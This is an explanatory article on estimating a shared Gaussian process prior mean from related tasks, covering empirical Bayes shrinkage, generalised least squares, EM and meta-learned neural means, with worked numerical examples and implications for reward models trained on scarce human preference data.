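# Learning a Gaussian process prior mean from related tasks, and what it implies for reward models fitted to scarce human feedback

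## What is a Gaussian process prior mean, and what does it mean to learn one from related tasks?

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians use it to estimate an unknown function from a modest number of noisy measurements and to quantify the uncertainty of the estimate at every input. The prior mean is the function a GP predicts before any data arrive. Most users set it to zero, but when data are scarce it can be better to estimate it from earlier problems of the same kind. For example, a hospital that wants a dose–response curve for a new patient can start from the average curve of its previous patients and correct it as the new patient's results come in.

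AI developers face a similar shortage. They train reward models, which score an AI system's outputs, on human judgements, and they may have only a handful from any one person or specialised subject. Starting from an average over other people or subjects seems like the natural remedy. But little published work connects learned GP prior means with reward models, so most conclusions about reward models drawn from GP results are inferences.

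### The prior mean and the posterior mean

The formal definition concerns finite lists of inputs. A function f follows a GP if, for every choice of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the values f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) have a joint normal distribution. Two ingredients fix that distribution, as Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, set out. The mean function m(x) gives the expected value at each input. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common kernel is the squared exponential, which for a single input variable is

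k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here s² is the prior variance of the function at any input, and the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance decays as two inputs move apart. The longer the lengthscale, the more slowly the function varies.

Now suppose there are measurements y at inputs X, each equal to the function's value plus independent normal noise of variance σ². Bayes' theorem turns the prior GP into a posterior GP, whose mean at a new input x∗ is

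m(x∗) + k(x∗, X) (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m(X)),

where K is the matrix of prior covariances among the measured inputs and I is the identity matrix. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The term y − m(X) is the gap between the measurements and what the prior mean predicted for them. The inverse matrix discounts that gap for noise, and also for redundancy, since two measurements at nearly the same input carry less information than two at distant ones. The term k(x∗, X) carries the discounted gap over to the new input, in proportion to how strongly the function's value there covaries with its values at the measured inputs. The result is a correction, and the formula adds it to m(x∗). Far from all the data the covariances are close to zero, the correction vanishes, and the prediction is simply the prior mean.

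Benavoli and Azzimonti use the example of a woman, Alice, and her preferred temperature at home. With invented numbers, suppose Alice rates her comfort from 0 to 10, and earlier people's ratings give a prior mean of 6 at 19 °C, 7 at 21 °C and 2 at 27 °C. The prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25 and the lengthscale is 2 °C. Alice gives one rating, an 8 at 19 °C, which is two points above the prior mean. The prediction at 19 °C rises to 6 + (1/1.25) × 2 = 7.6. The prior covariance between 19 °C and 21 °C is 0.61, so the prediction at 21 °C rises from 7 to about 8. The covariance between 19 °C and 27 °C is only 0.0003, so the prediction at 27 °C stays at 2. A zero prior mean would instead predict a comfort of 0 at 27 °C. The usual fix, subtracting the average rating first, would predict 8 there, because the average of Alice's one rating is 8.

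A well-chosen kernel cannot, in general, replace a well-chosen mean. Fortuin, Strathmann and Rätsch (2019), in *Meta-Learning Mean Functions for Gaussian Processes*, observe that researchers who keep the zero mean and tune only the kernel implicitly assume that it can. Under a zero-mean GP, a function f and its mirror image −f are equally probable whatever the kernel, so the knowledge that people are comfortable rather than miserable at 20 °C has to go into the mean.

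The posterior variance is k(x∗, x∗) − k(x∗, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x∗), which contains neither m nor y. With the kernel and noise held fixed, the uncertainty band around a prediction is therefore equally wide whether the prior mean is excellent or badly wrong.

### Many tasks, one prior

A task, in what follows, is one function to be learned from its own data set. Learning a prior mean requires several tasks and an assumption that connects them. Wang, Kim and Kaelbling (2018), in *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior*, state the usual one plainly, as a model with two levels:

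- At the upper level there is one GP with mean m and kernel k, both unknown, and each task's function fᵢ is an independent draw from it.
- At the lower level, each measurement in task i is the value of fᵢ at some input plus independent normal noise.

The prior mean m is thus the average function over the population of tasks, including tasks not yet seen. It doesn't have to equal any single task's function.

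There are four ways to model data from related tasks. With no pooling, analysts fit each task from its own data alone. This respects the differences between tasks but, as the University of Toronto's lecture notes *Hierarchical models* point out, gives unreliable estimates for a group with two observations. With complete pooling, they fit one function to all the data and so assume that the tasks do not differ. Empirical Bayes and full Bayes both produce partial pooling, or shrinkage, which moves each task's estimate towards the average of all tasks, and moves it further when the task has little data.

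Empirical and full Bayes differ in how they handle an unknown prior. Let η stand for everything that defines the prior (here the mean function, the kernel's parameters and the noise level). A full Bayesian puts a hyper-prior on η, which is a prior over the prior's parameters, computes how plausible each value of η is given all the data, and averages the predictions for a task over those values, weighted by plausibility. An empirical Bayesian computes a single best estimate of η from the data, for instance estimating the mean function by averaging the earlier tasks at each input, and then treats that estimate as known.

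Some Bayesians object to empirical Bayes. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) argues that it uses the same data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it, and that it ignores the uncertainty in the estimate of η, which makes its intervals too narrow. The first objection is much weaker here because, as Fortuin and colleagues stress, the new task's data are not used to estimate the prior. The second still applies, but how much it matters depends largely on the number of tasks. Polson and colleagues accept that empirical Bayes comes close to full Bayes when there are many groups, but can be far from it when there are few.

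Both methods need a reason to think that one task is informative about another, and the standard reason is exchangeability. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) defines a set of random quantities as exchangeable when their joint distribution stays the same under every permutation of their labels. For tasks, this means that nothing known in advance distinguishes one from another. Bernardo gives the example of a drug trial with varying doses and with men and women from different ethnic groups. An analyst would hesitate to treat all the responses as exchangeable, but it is often reasonable to do so within one combination of dose, sex and ethnic group.

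Exchangeable units can still differ from one another. Gelman (2022), in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, recalls that in 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to exchangeable priors for schools because schools differ widely. Gelman answers that the model already allows schools to differ by any amount, provided that the analyst cannot say beforehand in which direction any particular school will differ. If the analyst can say, for example because one school is selective, the judgement of exchangeability fails as it stands.

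De Finetti's representation theorem connects this judgement to the two-level model. If a sequence of tasks is exchangeable and could in principle continue forever, then the tasks behave exactly like independent draws from some unknown common distribution. An analyst who judges the tasks exchangeable has therefore already accepted a shared prior, and does not need to believe that any physical mechanism draws the tasks. But the theorem establishes only that such a prior exists. That the prior is a GP with a particular mean is a further assumption, which the data may contradict.

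### How far to shrink

The simplest case has one number per task in place of a function. Let the true value θᵢ of task i come from a population with mean μ and between-task variance τ². Let dᵢ be an estimate of θᵢ from the task's own data, unbiased and with sampling variance V. Consider the compromise w·dᵢ + (1 − w)·μ for some weight w between 0 and 1. Its error has two independent parts, w times the sampling error and (1 − w) times the distance of the true value from the population mean, so the expected squared error is

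w²V + (1 − w)²τ².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wV = (1 − w)τ², and hence the best weight,

ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

The expected squared error at this weight is ωV, which is always less than V, the expected squared error of the task's own estimate. The combined estimate is close to μ when tasks hardly differ, because τ² is small, and close to the task's own estimate when the task has plenty of data, because V is small. When a task has n observations, each with noise variance σ², V equals σ²/n and the weight becomes nτ²/(nτ² + σ²), which is the form Bernardo gives. It is also the GP formula above for a single input, with prior variance τ² and noise variance V.

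The classic example comes from baseball. In *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, Efron (2010) uses the batting averages of 18 major-league players, each with 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season, to predict how well they will hit for the rest of it. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits, an average of .400, while the group averaged .265. The sampling variance of one player's average is about .265 × .735 / 45 = .0043, which gives a standard deviation of .066. The 18 averages are only a little more spread out than chance alone would make them, so Efron's estimate of ω is low, about .21, which implies a between-player standard deviation of roughly .034. The shrunken estimate for Clemente is .265 + .21 × (.400 − .265), or about .293 (.294 in Efron, who doesn't round ω). Clemente hit .346 for the rest of the season. Across all 18 players, the total squared error of the shrunken estimates was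 28% of that of the raw averages.

In the same figures, the weight ω grows with the number of attempts, n. With this much noise and this little variation between players, ω is about n/(n + 170), which gives 6% after 10 attempts, 21% after 45, and 50% only after 170. These figures don't measure how much people's preferences differ, so 170 can't be used to estimate how many judgements a reward model needs from each person. The formula may carry over to reward models, but the variances have to be estimated from preference data.

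Efron and Morris (1975), who first published the example in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, deliberately included Clemente because they knew from earlier seasons that he was an unusually good hitter. For them, the 18 players were therefore not strictly exchangeable. On their transformed scale, shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 batters, but Clemente's was one of the three it made worse.

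These ideas have two sources. Robbins (1956), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, showed that when an estimation problem recurs with a fixed but unknown prior, past observations can be used in place of the prior. For Poisson counts, the estimate of the mean after observing a count of x is x + 1 times the number of cases so far with count x + 1, divided by the number with count x. At about the same time, Charles Stein proved that estimating each of three or more normal means by its own observation is never the best choice for total squared error. In 1961, Willard James and Stein gave an explicit shrinkage rule that does better whatever the true means are. Efron and Morris recast that rule in the 1970s as empirical Bayes, with the amount of shrinkage estimated from the data. Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, treat both discoveries as ways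 of combining an ensemble of exchangeable decision problems.

Stein's result holds even for unrelated quantities, which many people have found paradoxical. Gelman's explanation is that unrelated quantities usually lie far apart, so the estimated τ² is large and the estimates shrink very little. The result also guarantees an improvement only in total squared error, so individual estimates can get worse. In a simulation of ten means that Efron reports, nine improved, but the squared error for the outlier nearly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.04. If each task is a person, the outlier whose estimate could get worse is someone with unusual preferences.

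### Reward models, and three meanings of "calibrated"

A reward model takes an output of an AI system, such as an answer to a question or the path of a robot arm, and returns a number meant to reflect how good people would judge it to be. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the system to produce outputs that score highly. People sometimes judge outputs by rating them on a scale, but very often they see two outputs and pick the better one.

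The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a person prefers output A to output B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe one derivation of the formula, in which the person perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is the logistic form. Normal errors give a very similar curve, the probit. The formula depends only on the difference in rewards, so comparisons alone cannot determine the overall level of a reward function.

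A GP can serve as the prior for r, and Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial is largely about doing this. The posterior formula given earlier assumes normal noise, so it holds only approximately for Bradley–Terry comparisons. Reward models for language systems are normally neural networks, but the two-level structure, with a population of reward functions above and each person's judgements below, still applies. A single reward model for all users corresponds to complete pooling.

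Researchers call a model "calibrated" in at least three senses, and pooling could improve one while leaving another alone or making it worse.

Score calibration means that predicted scores agree with the scores people give, in both level and scale. A model that predicts 4.5 out of 5 for answers people rate at 3.5 is poorly calibrated, even if it ranks every answer correctly.

A reward model has good probability calibration if its predicted probabilities match how often each output is chosen. For example, among comparisons where it gives the first output a 70% chance of winning, that output should win about 70% of the time. Adding two points to every reward ruins score calibration but doesn't change the predicted probabilities, because the constant cancels. Doubling every reward keeps the ranking but turns each 70% into 84%. Good probability calibration doesn't make a model useful, since a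 model that predicts 50% for every comparison is perfectly calibrated if the pairs come in random order.

Coverage is how often a method's uncertainty intervals contain the true value. For 95% intervals, it should be about 95%. Polson and colleagues say empirical Bayes tends to lose this property. Coverage doesn't apply to a reward model that outputs a single number without an interval.

When the data are human feedback, a "task" can reasonably mean several things. It may be a person, in which case fᵢ is that person's reward function and the prior mean is the average taste of the population. It may be a domain, such as computer code, medical advice or poetry, each with its own standard for a good answer. In robotics, it is usually a job for the robot, and fᵢ scores ways of moving. Wang and colleagues' planning problems are of this last kind, although their scores come from simulation rather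 than human judges.

The choice of what counts as a task determines how many tasks there are and how much data each one has. If 600 people each make 12 comparisons, spread evenly over three domains, treating people as tasks gives 600 tasks with 12 comparisons each, which is close to ideal for learning a prior mean. Treating domains as tasks gives three tasks with 2,400 comparisons each, so each task has plenty of its own data, but the average over tasks is estimated from only three functions. The meaning of τ² also changes, from how much people disagree to how much the standard for a good answer varies between domains. One may be large and the other small, so evidence that pooling helps across people is not evidence that it helps across domains.

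## How is the shared prior mean computed?

When every earlier task has measurements at the same inputs, an analyst can compute the shared mean by averaging the tasks at each input. In real data, the inputs usually differ between tasks. For example, one patient might have blood tests on days 1 and 4, another on days 2, 3 and 9, and a third only on day 7. The analyst then has to weight the tasks, assume a shape for the mean function, or fill in missing values. Four estimators cover the common cases. They all assume the two-level model and need the kernel as well as the mean.

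### When all tasks have the same inputs

Suppose each of N tasks has one noisy measurement at each of the same M inputs. In their 2018 paper on robot planning, Wang and colleagues arrange such data in a table with a row for each task and a column for each input. They estimate the prior mean at an input as the average of its column. They estimate the covariance between two inputs as the sample covariance of the two columns, which is calculated by multiplying each task's deviations from the two column averages, adding up the products, and dividing by N − 1.

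Take Alice's room temperatures again, and suppose that her prior mean came from three earlier people.

| | 19 °C | 21 °C | 27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The sample variance at 19 °C is 1. The covariance between 19 °C and 21 °C is 0.5, and between 19 °C and 27 °C it is −0.5. Alice's rating of 8 at 19 °C, two points above the average, therefore moves the prediction at 21 °C from 7 to 8, and the prediction at 27 °C from 2 to 1. With the squared exponential kernel, the prediction at 27 °C did not change, because 19 and 27 are far apart. The sample covariance is computed from the ratings alone, regardless of distance, and among these three people, whoever was happier at 19 °C tended to be less happy at 27 °C. Three people are too few to establish such a pattern, but a few hundred could be enough.

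Computing the mean without measuring distances between inputs is useful when the inputs have no natural geometry. In one of the robot problems, the inputs were 162 ways of grasping an object, and the tasks were 1,800 earlier arrangements of obstacles. A grasp includes angles, for which ordinary distance is a poor measure of similarity.

The sample covariance includes the measurement noise, so it estimates k + σ²I rather than k. Wang and colleagues use it directly in the posterior formula, without estimating σ² separately. This treats the noise as part of the function, so the prediction at an input the new task has already measured equals the measurement. Alice's prediction at 19 °C becomes 8 instead of the 7.6 calculated earlier. Shrinking predictions at measured inputs toward the prior mean requires a separate noise estimate, for example from repeated ratings of the same temperature.

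At any input x, the error variance of the estimated mean is (k(x, x) + σ²)/N, so halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. The estimate can be useful even if the true distribution of functions isn't a GP. In *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, the estimated GP converges to the GP closest to the true distribution as fully observed tasks accumulate. Closest here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another.

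If only some measurements are missing, Wang and colleagues suggest matrix completion, which fills the gaps in a table by assuming that a few underlying patterns generate all its rows. For densely measured curves, Lin and colleagues interpolate each curve and then take the sample mean and covariance. Neither shortcut suits tasks with a handful of scattered measurements.

### When the mean is a combination of known features

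An analyst who is willing to assume a shape for the mean function needs no common inputs at all. Let the mean be m(x) = φ(x)ᵀβ, where φ(x) is a list of known features of the input and β is a list of unknown coefficients. For room temperature, the features might be 1, x and x², which make the mean a parabola. Write Φᵢ for the matrix of features at task i's inputs, one row per measurement. Given β, the measurements yᵢ are jointly normal with mean Φᵢβ and covariance

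Cᵢ = Kᵢ + σ²I,

where Kᵢ holds the prior covariances among that task's inputs. Different tasks are independent of each other once β is fixed. The most likely β therefore minimises the sum over tasks of (yᵢ − Φᵢβ)ᵀCᵢ⁻¹(yᵢ − Φᵢβ), and setting the derivative to zero gives

β̂ = (Σ ΦᵢᵀCᵢ⁻¹Φᵢ)⁻¹ Σ ΦᵢᵀCᵢ⁻¹yᵢ.

Statisticians call this generalised least squares. The matrix Cᵢ⁻¹ reduces the weight given to repeated information, since all the measurements in one task share that task's departure from the mean. For example, the tenth measurement of an unusual patient mostly confirms that this patient is unusual, whereas ordinary least squares would treat it as independent evidence about the mean.

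The discount is easiest to see when every task's function is a constant. The only feature is the number 1, β is a single number μ, and the formula makes μ a weighted average of the task averages. Each task's weight is 1/(τ² + V), where τ² is the between-task variance and V is the task's sampling variance. For example, suppose τ² is 1, the noise variance is 4, and three tasks have 1, 4 and 16 observations.

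| Task | Observations | Own average | V | Weight | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 5.67 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.67 |
| C | 16 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 7.67 |

The shared mean is (0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.8 × 8) / 1.5, or 6.33. Because τ² is 1, the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are also the shrinkage weights ω. Task A's estimate is therefore 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6.33 = 5.67, most of which comes from the other two tasks. Task B's estimate is also 5.67, but only by coincidence.

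With these variances, the weighted estimate of the mean has an average squared error of 0.67, compared with 0.81 for pooling all 21 observations and 0.92 for averaging the three task averages. Pooling gives 7.19, because 16 of the observations come from task C. Averaging the task averages gives 5.33, because task A's one noisy observation counts as much as task C's sixteen. Pooling would be best if the tasks didn't differ at all, and weighting tasks equally becomes best as the differences between tasks grow much larger than the noise.

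No task's weight can exceed 1/τ², which is 1 in this example, so even a million observations of task C would raise its weight only from 0.8 to 1. Sixteen further observations reduce the error variance of the shared mean from 0.67 to 0.63 if they all come from task C, but to 0.21 if they come from sixteen new tasks, one each. A team trying to estimate an average reward function should therefore probably recruit more people before asking the same people more questions, although this is an inference from the formula for measured values.

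Wang and colleagues (2018) use a simpler version. They fit the coefficients separately for each task by ordinary least squares, average them with equal weights, and use their sample covariance to build the kernel. In their setting, where all tasks have the same inputs and the kernel is built from the same features as the mean, equal weighting gives the same result as generalised least squares. The simpler version cannot use a task with fewer measurements than features, because its coefficients then have no unique fit. Generalised least squares can still use such a task, which matters when each person supplies only a few judgements.

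### A neural-network mean

For inputs such as text or images, nobody can write down a good list of features in advance. Fortuin and colleagues use a neural network as the mean function and fit it by marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the prior gives to a task's measurements after averaging over all the functions the prior allows. Writing rᵢ = yᵢ − m(Xᵢ) for the gaps between task i's measurements and the network's outputs, the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

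½ rᵢᵀCᵢ⁻¹rᵢ + ½ log |Cᵢ| + (nᵢ/2) log 2π,

where nᵢ is the number of measurements and |Cᵢ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. The loss is the sum of this quantity over the earlier tasks. The algorithm is short:

1. Take one earlier task and compute its loss with the current mean network and kernel.
2. Change the parameters of both by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.
3. Do the same for the next task, and keep cycling through the tasks until the parameters settle.
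4. Freeze the parameters and use the result as the prior for the new task.

If the network is a weighted sum of fixed features and the kernel is also fixed, minimising this loss gives the generalised least squares estimate. The neural version therefore discounts repeated measurements of one task in the same way, but it has no closed-form solution, and training is not guaranteed to reach the minimum of the loss.

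The loss penalises a needlessly flexible kernel but, as Fortuin and colleagues point out, not a needlessly flexible mean. Its first term measures misfit, and its second grows as the kernel allows a wider range of functions. If the mean were a large network fitted to the new task's few measurements, it could pass through every one of them and learn nothing useful. They therefore fit the mean only to earlier tasks, though it can overfit those if there are few of them.

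Wang, Dahl and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-trained Gaussian processes for Bayesian optimization*, reach the same loss from another direction. Bayesian optimisation is the search for a function's best input in few evaluations, with a GP as the guide. Their method, HyperBO, applies it to the settings of machine-learning systems. A task is one combination of model and data set, and its function gives the error rate for each choice of settings. They set out to minimise the KL divergence between the unknown true GP and the fitted one. Since nobody knows the true GP, they offer two approximations:

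- The average negative log marginal likelihood over tasks, which is Fortuin and colleagues' loss divided by the number of tasks. It works wherever the measurements lie.
- The empirical KL divergence. This first computes the sample mean and covariance at inputs that the tasks have in common, and then fits the network and kernel to the resulting normal distribution. It needs matching inputs, but it uses the observed correlations directly, and a value of zero means a perfect match to that distribution. A likelihood has no such natural stopping point.

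Both approximations give the sample mean and covariance (dividing by N instead of N − 1) when the set of inputs is finite, the data are complete, there are at least as many tasks as inputs, and the form of the prior is unrestricted. With fewer tasks than inputs, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, and HyperBO compares the two distributions only along the directions in which the observed tasks vary.

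The KL divergence between two GPs is defined by the worst case over sets of inputs, which would justify giving extra weight to the tasks the prior fits worst. HyperBO weights all tasks equally, which Wang and colleagues found sufficient in their experiments. When each task is a person, choosing the weights means choosing between a prior that suits the typical person and one that also has to accommodate people with unusual tastes.

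Summing over tasks keeps the computation manageable. Most of the work is inverting each task's covariance matrix. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of measurements in each task, but only in proportion to the number of tasks. For 1,000 tasks with 50 measurements each, the inversions take about 1,000 × 50³ operations. A GP that models all 50,000 measurements jointly, with correlations between tasks, takes about 50,000³, a million times as many.

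### Filling in what each task is missing

Expectation-maximisation (EM) can estimate the mean without assuming its shape or requiring all tasks to be measured at the same inputs. It is a general method for fitting a model to incomplete data. Here, the missing data are each task's function values at the inputs where it was not measured. EM starts with a rough guess at the prior and uses it to predict the missing values. It then updates the prior's mean and covariance using these predictions and the measurements, and repeats both steps.

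*Learning Gaussian Process Kernels via Hierarchical Bayes* (Schwaighofer, Tresp and Yu, 2004) was an early application, to taste in art. Its data came from 190 users, who each rated a random selection from 642 paintings as "like", "dislike" or "not sure", about 89 paintings per user. Each user is a task and each painting is an input. Each round of EM has two steps.

- **E-step.** For each user i, apply the GP posterior formula with the current prior mean and covariance. This gives a predicted rating for all 642 paintings, f̃ᵢ, and a posterior covariance matrix, Pᵢ, for the uncertainty in those predictions.
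- **M-step.** The new prior mean m is the average of the f̃ᵢ over users. The new prior covariance is the average of (f̃ᵢ − m)(f̃ᵢ − m)ᵀ + Pᵢ. The noise variance is updated as well, from the gaps between actual and predicted ratings and the uncertainty in the predictions.

The M-step can weight all tasks equally because the E-step has already done the weighting. A task with little data gets a filled-in value close to the current mean, so it does little to move the mean. In the three-task example, weighting the raw task averages equally gave the mistaken 5.33. If EM starts there, with τ² held at 1 and the noise variance at 4, the E-step shrinks the three task averages toward 5.33, giving 4.87, 5.17 and 7.47, which average 5.83. The next rounds give 6.08 and 6.21, and the distance to 6.33 halves each time.

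The M-step includes the term Pᵢ because filled-in values are less spread out than true ones. Around a mean of 6.33, the squared deviations of the three shrunken estimates average only 0.89. Their posterior variances are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The new estimate of τ² is the sum of the two averages, 1.39. Without Pᵢ it would be 0.89, and repeated rounds would shrink the task estimates too far toward the shared mean.

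A covariance matrix for 642 paintings has more than 206,000 distinct entries, and the users supplied only about 17,000 ratings. To keep the solution stable, Schwaighofer and colleagues add a hyper-prior that works like extra, invented tasks. With A invented tasks whose mean is μ₀, the M-step for the mean becomes (Aμ₀ + Σ f̃ᵢ)/(N + A). The covariance has a similar formula. They report that the predictions were not sensitive to the hyper-prior's settings and that EM needed only four to six rounds. The method does need at least some paintings to have ratings from more than one user. If people compare paintings instead of rating them, the posterior in the E-step is no longer normal and has to be approximated.

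This version of EM learns a prior only for the paintings in the data. Schwaighofer and colleagues extended it to new paintings using image features such as colour and texture, but the predictions were much weaker because these features poorly predict whether someone will like a painting.

Lin and colleagues remove the need for a fixed list of inputs. They choose M reference inputs Z and treat each task's values there, uᵢ, as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. A conventional kernel, the base kernel, connects the reference inputs to wherever task i has its measurements, through the interpolation weights

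Wᵢ = k_base(Xᵢ, Z) k_base(Z, Z)⁻¹.

The measurements yᵢ then have mean Wᵢuᵢ and noise variance σ². The E-step computes the posterior mean and covariance of uᵢ for each task, even if the task has no measurement at any reference input, and the M-step averages them as before.

Interpolation causes trouble far from the reference inputs, where the weights fall to zero. Suppose the reference inputs are 19, 21 and 27 °C, the base kernel has a lengthscale of 2 °C, and someone asks about 35 °C. The weights are all below 0.001. The learned prior mean there would be about 0 and so would the prior variance, which amounts to near certainty about a temperature nobody has rated. Lin and colleagues avoid this by interpolating only the difference between what EM has learned and a base prior:

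m(x) = m_base(x) + Wₓ(μ − m_base(Z)),

k(x, x′) = k_base(x, x′) + Wₓ(Σ − k_base(Z, Z))Wₓ′ᵀ.

At the reference inputs, these formulas return the EM estimates exactly. At 35 °C, the second terms vanish, and the prior returns to the base mean and the base kernel's full variance. In one test, each past task had measurements in only one of two overlapping intervals. The learned prior showed a periodic pattern across both intervals and returned to the base kernel outside them.

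Because this method places few restrictions on the prior, it has many parameters to estimate. With 50 reference inputs, it must estimate 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances. Lin and colleagues accept that when past data are scarce, it may be better to assume a more restrictive form for the prior, as the feature-based estimator does.

### Why the mean and the kernel have to be estimated together

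The estimates of the mean and the kernel depend on each other, because the weights in generalised least squares contain the kernel and the sample covariance is computed from deviations from the mean. In the three-task example, τ² was fixed at 1. Estimating it by maximum likelihood instead gives about 2.6. The larger τ² makes the task weights more equal, which moves the shared mean from 6.33 to about 5.96. Task A's estimate falls from 5.67 to about 4.8.

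A more basic ambiguity is that tasks lying well above zero could reflect either a high mean or a zero mean with functions that vary a great deal. If an analyst keeps the mean at zero and fits only the kernel, maximum likelihood gives a τ² of about 33 for the same three tasks. This prior predicts a fourth task at around 0, give or take 5.7, whereas the fitted mean put it around 6, give or take 1.6. With so large a variance, the estimates barely shrink, and task A's moves in the wrong direction, from its own average of 3 to 2.7, although both other tasks are higher.

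Data from several tasks can distinguish a high prior mean from a large prior variance. A GP with mean zero and a large variance would produce some tasks far below zero as well as some far above, so when all of them are far above, a high mean with a small variance fits better. Wang and colleagues note in the HyperBO paper that with only one task, the sample mean is that task's own data and the sample covariance is zero. With a few tasks, the same problem persists in a milder form. The likelihood penalizes a flexible kernel but not a flexible mean, so a flexible mean will absorb deviations that the tasks share only by chance. The fitted kernel then has too little variance, and the new task's data get too little weight.

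Leroy, Latouche and colleagues (2020), in *MAGMA*, give the shared mean a GP prior of its own. Task i's measurements are the sum of a mean function common to all tasks, a deviation specific to the task, and noise. The mean function has one kernel and the deviations have another. The unknown in the E-step is now the mean function itself, and if all tasks have the same inputs its posterior is normal with

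precision K₀⁻¹ + Σ Cᵢ⁻¹ and mean (K₀⁻¹ + Σ Cᵢ⁻¹)⁻¹ (K₀⁻¹m₀ + Σ Cᵢ⁻¹yᵢ),

where m₀ and K₀ are the prior mean and covariance of the shared function, and precision is the inverse of covariance. A similar formula covers tasks with different inputs. The M-step refits the kernels' parameters, either separately for each task or in common.

This method is generalised least squares with a hyper-prior added, and the hyper-prior matters less as tasks accumulate. The method's advantage is that its predictions include the uncertainty in the mean. In the three-task example with τ² at 1 and a very vague hyper-prior, the shared mean is 6.33 with variance 0.67. The predicted value for a fourth task therefore has variance 1.67, whereas plain empirical Bayes would give 1. The kernels' parameters are still point estimates. EM can stop at a local maximum of the likelihood, so Leroy and colleagues run it briefly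 from several starting points.

### Passing one task's posterior on to the next

Another way to reuse past tasks is to start each new task from the posterior of the previous one, without a shared mean. The 2023 survey *Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization* describes such a scheme by Golovin and colleagues, who developed Google's Vizier optimisation service.

As the survey describes it, the analyst fits a GP to the first task, subtracts its posterior mean from the second task's measurements, fits a new GP to the residuals, and adds the two means. Each later task repeats this process, starting from the latest sum. To estimate the uncertainty, the analyst takes a geometric average of the old and new standard deviations, weighted by data set size. This average is a rule of thumb and does not follow from Bayes' theorem.

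Tighineanu, Skubch and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Learning with Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization*, compare passing on the posterior mean alone with passing on the covariance too. In the full version, the new task's prior mean is the old task's posterior mean, and its prior covariance is

k_new + (posterior covariance of the old task),

where k_new describes how the new task differs from the old one. In their illustration the old task has data only at negative inputs, and the new task has four measurements between 1 and 4. With the mean alone, the uncertainty band at positive inputs is too narrow, because the calculation ignores how little the old task revealed there. With the covariance included, the band is suitably wide.

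The term k_new is essential because, without it, applying Bayes' theorem would mean treating all the tasks as measurements of a single function. With a very vague prior, the final answer in the three-task example would then be 7.19, the same as pooling all the observations together.

Even with k_new, the order of the tasks affects the result. Two tasks that each vary around a shared mean with variance 1 differ from each other with variance 2, so k_new is 2 here. Passing the posterior from A to B to C gives a prior mean of 7.74 for a fourth task, while passing it from C to B to A gives 4.75. The shared mean is 6.33 in any order, as it should be if the tasks are exchangeable. Passing the posterior on makes more sense when the tasks form a real sequence and each task resembles the one before it, as one person's preferences might if they drift over time.

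Past tasks can also inform a new one all at once instead of one after another. *SMOG* (2026), a method for optimising several objectives together, starts from a zero-mean GP whose kernel includes correlations between tasks. Conditioning on the past data gives the new task a nonzero prior mean and a matching covariance, which the method builds from the posteriors of separate GPs, one for each past task. The order of the past tasks doesn't matter, and the remaining uncertainty about them carries over into the new prior.

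## How much does a learned prior mean help on a new task with little data?

A good prior mean matters most at the start of a new task. In the one-number model, the estimate puts weight 1 − ω on the prior mean, so an error of b in that mean adds (1 − ω)²b² to the expected squared error. With a between-task variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, this added error is 64% of b² after one observation, 25% after four and 4% after sixteen.

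With functions, the benefit can last longer, because a bad prior mean stays uncorrected at inputs far from the task's own data.

### A case that no kernel can fix

Fortuin and colleagues give an example in which the mean matters even with a good kernel. The function is zero over part of its input range and non-zero elsewhere, and it is observed without noise. For instance, a drug might do nothing below 50 mg and lower blood pressure at higher doses. A new patient has had three doses, all below 50 mg, and all three measured effects are zero.

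With a zero prior mean, the gap y − m(X) in the posterior formula is a list of zeros. The kernel only multiplies that list, so the predicted effect at 80 mg is zero whatever the kernel. If the prior mean is instead the true dose–response curve, learned from earlier patients, the gap is again zero, so the posterior mean equals the prior mean and the prediction at 80 mg is correct.

The example is deliberately extreme, since the learned mean is exactly right. It also concerns only the prediction, and a kernel with a large variance at high doses could still indicate that the effect there is unknown. Finally, the example depends on data being scarce. Fortuin and colleagues note that with enough measurements across the whole range, a suitable kernel can approximate the true function as closely as desired.

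### Better predictions, but not better uncertainty

In their simplest experiment, Fortuin and colleagues drew functions from a GP whose mean was a sine wave. They trained a neural-network mean on 1,000 of these functions and tested it on 200 others. With one measurement per new function, the mean squared error was 1.21 for a zero mean and 0.80 for the learned mean, almost as low as the 0.79 for the true mean. With 20 measurements, all three errors were zero to two decimal places, so the choice of mean made little difference.

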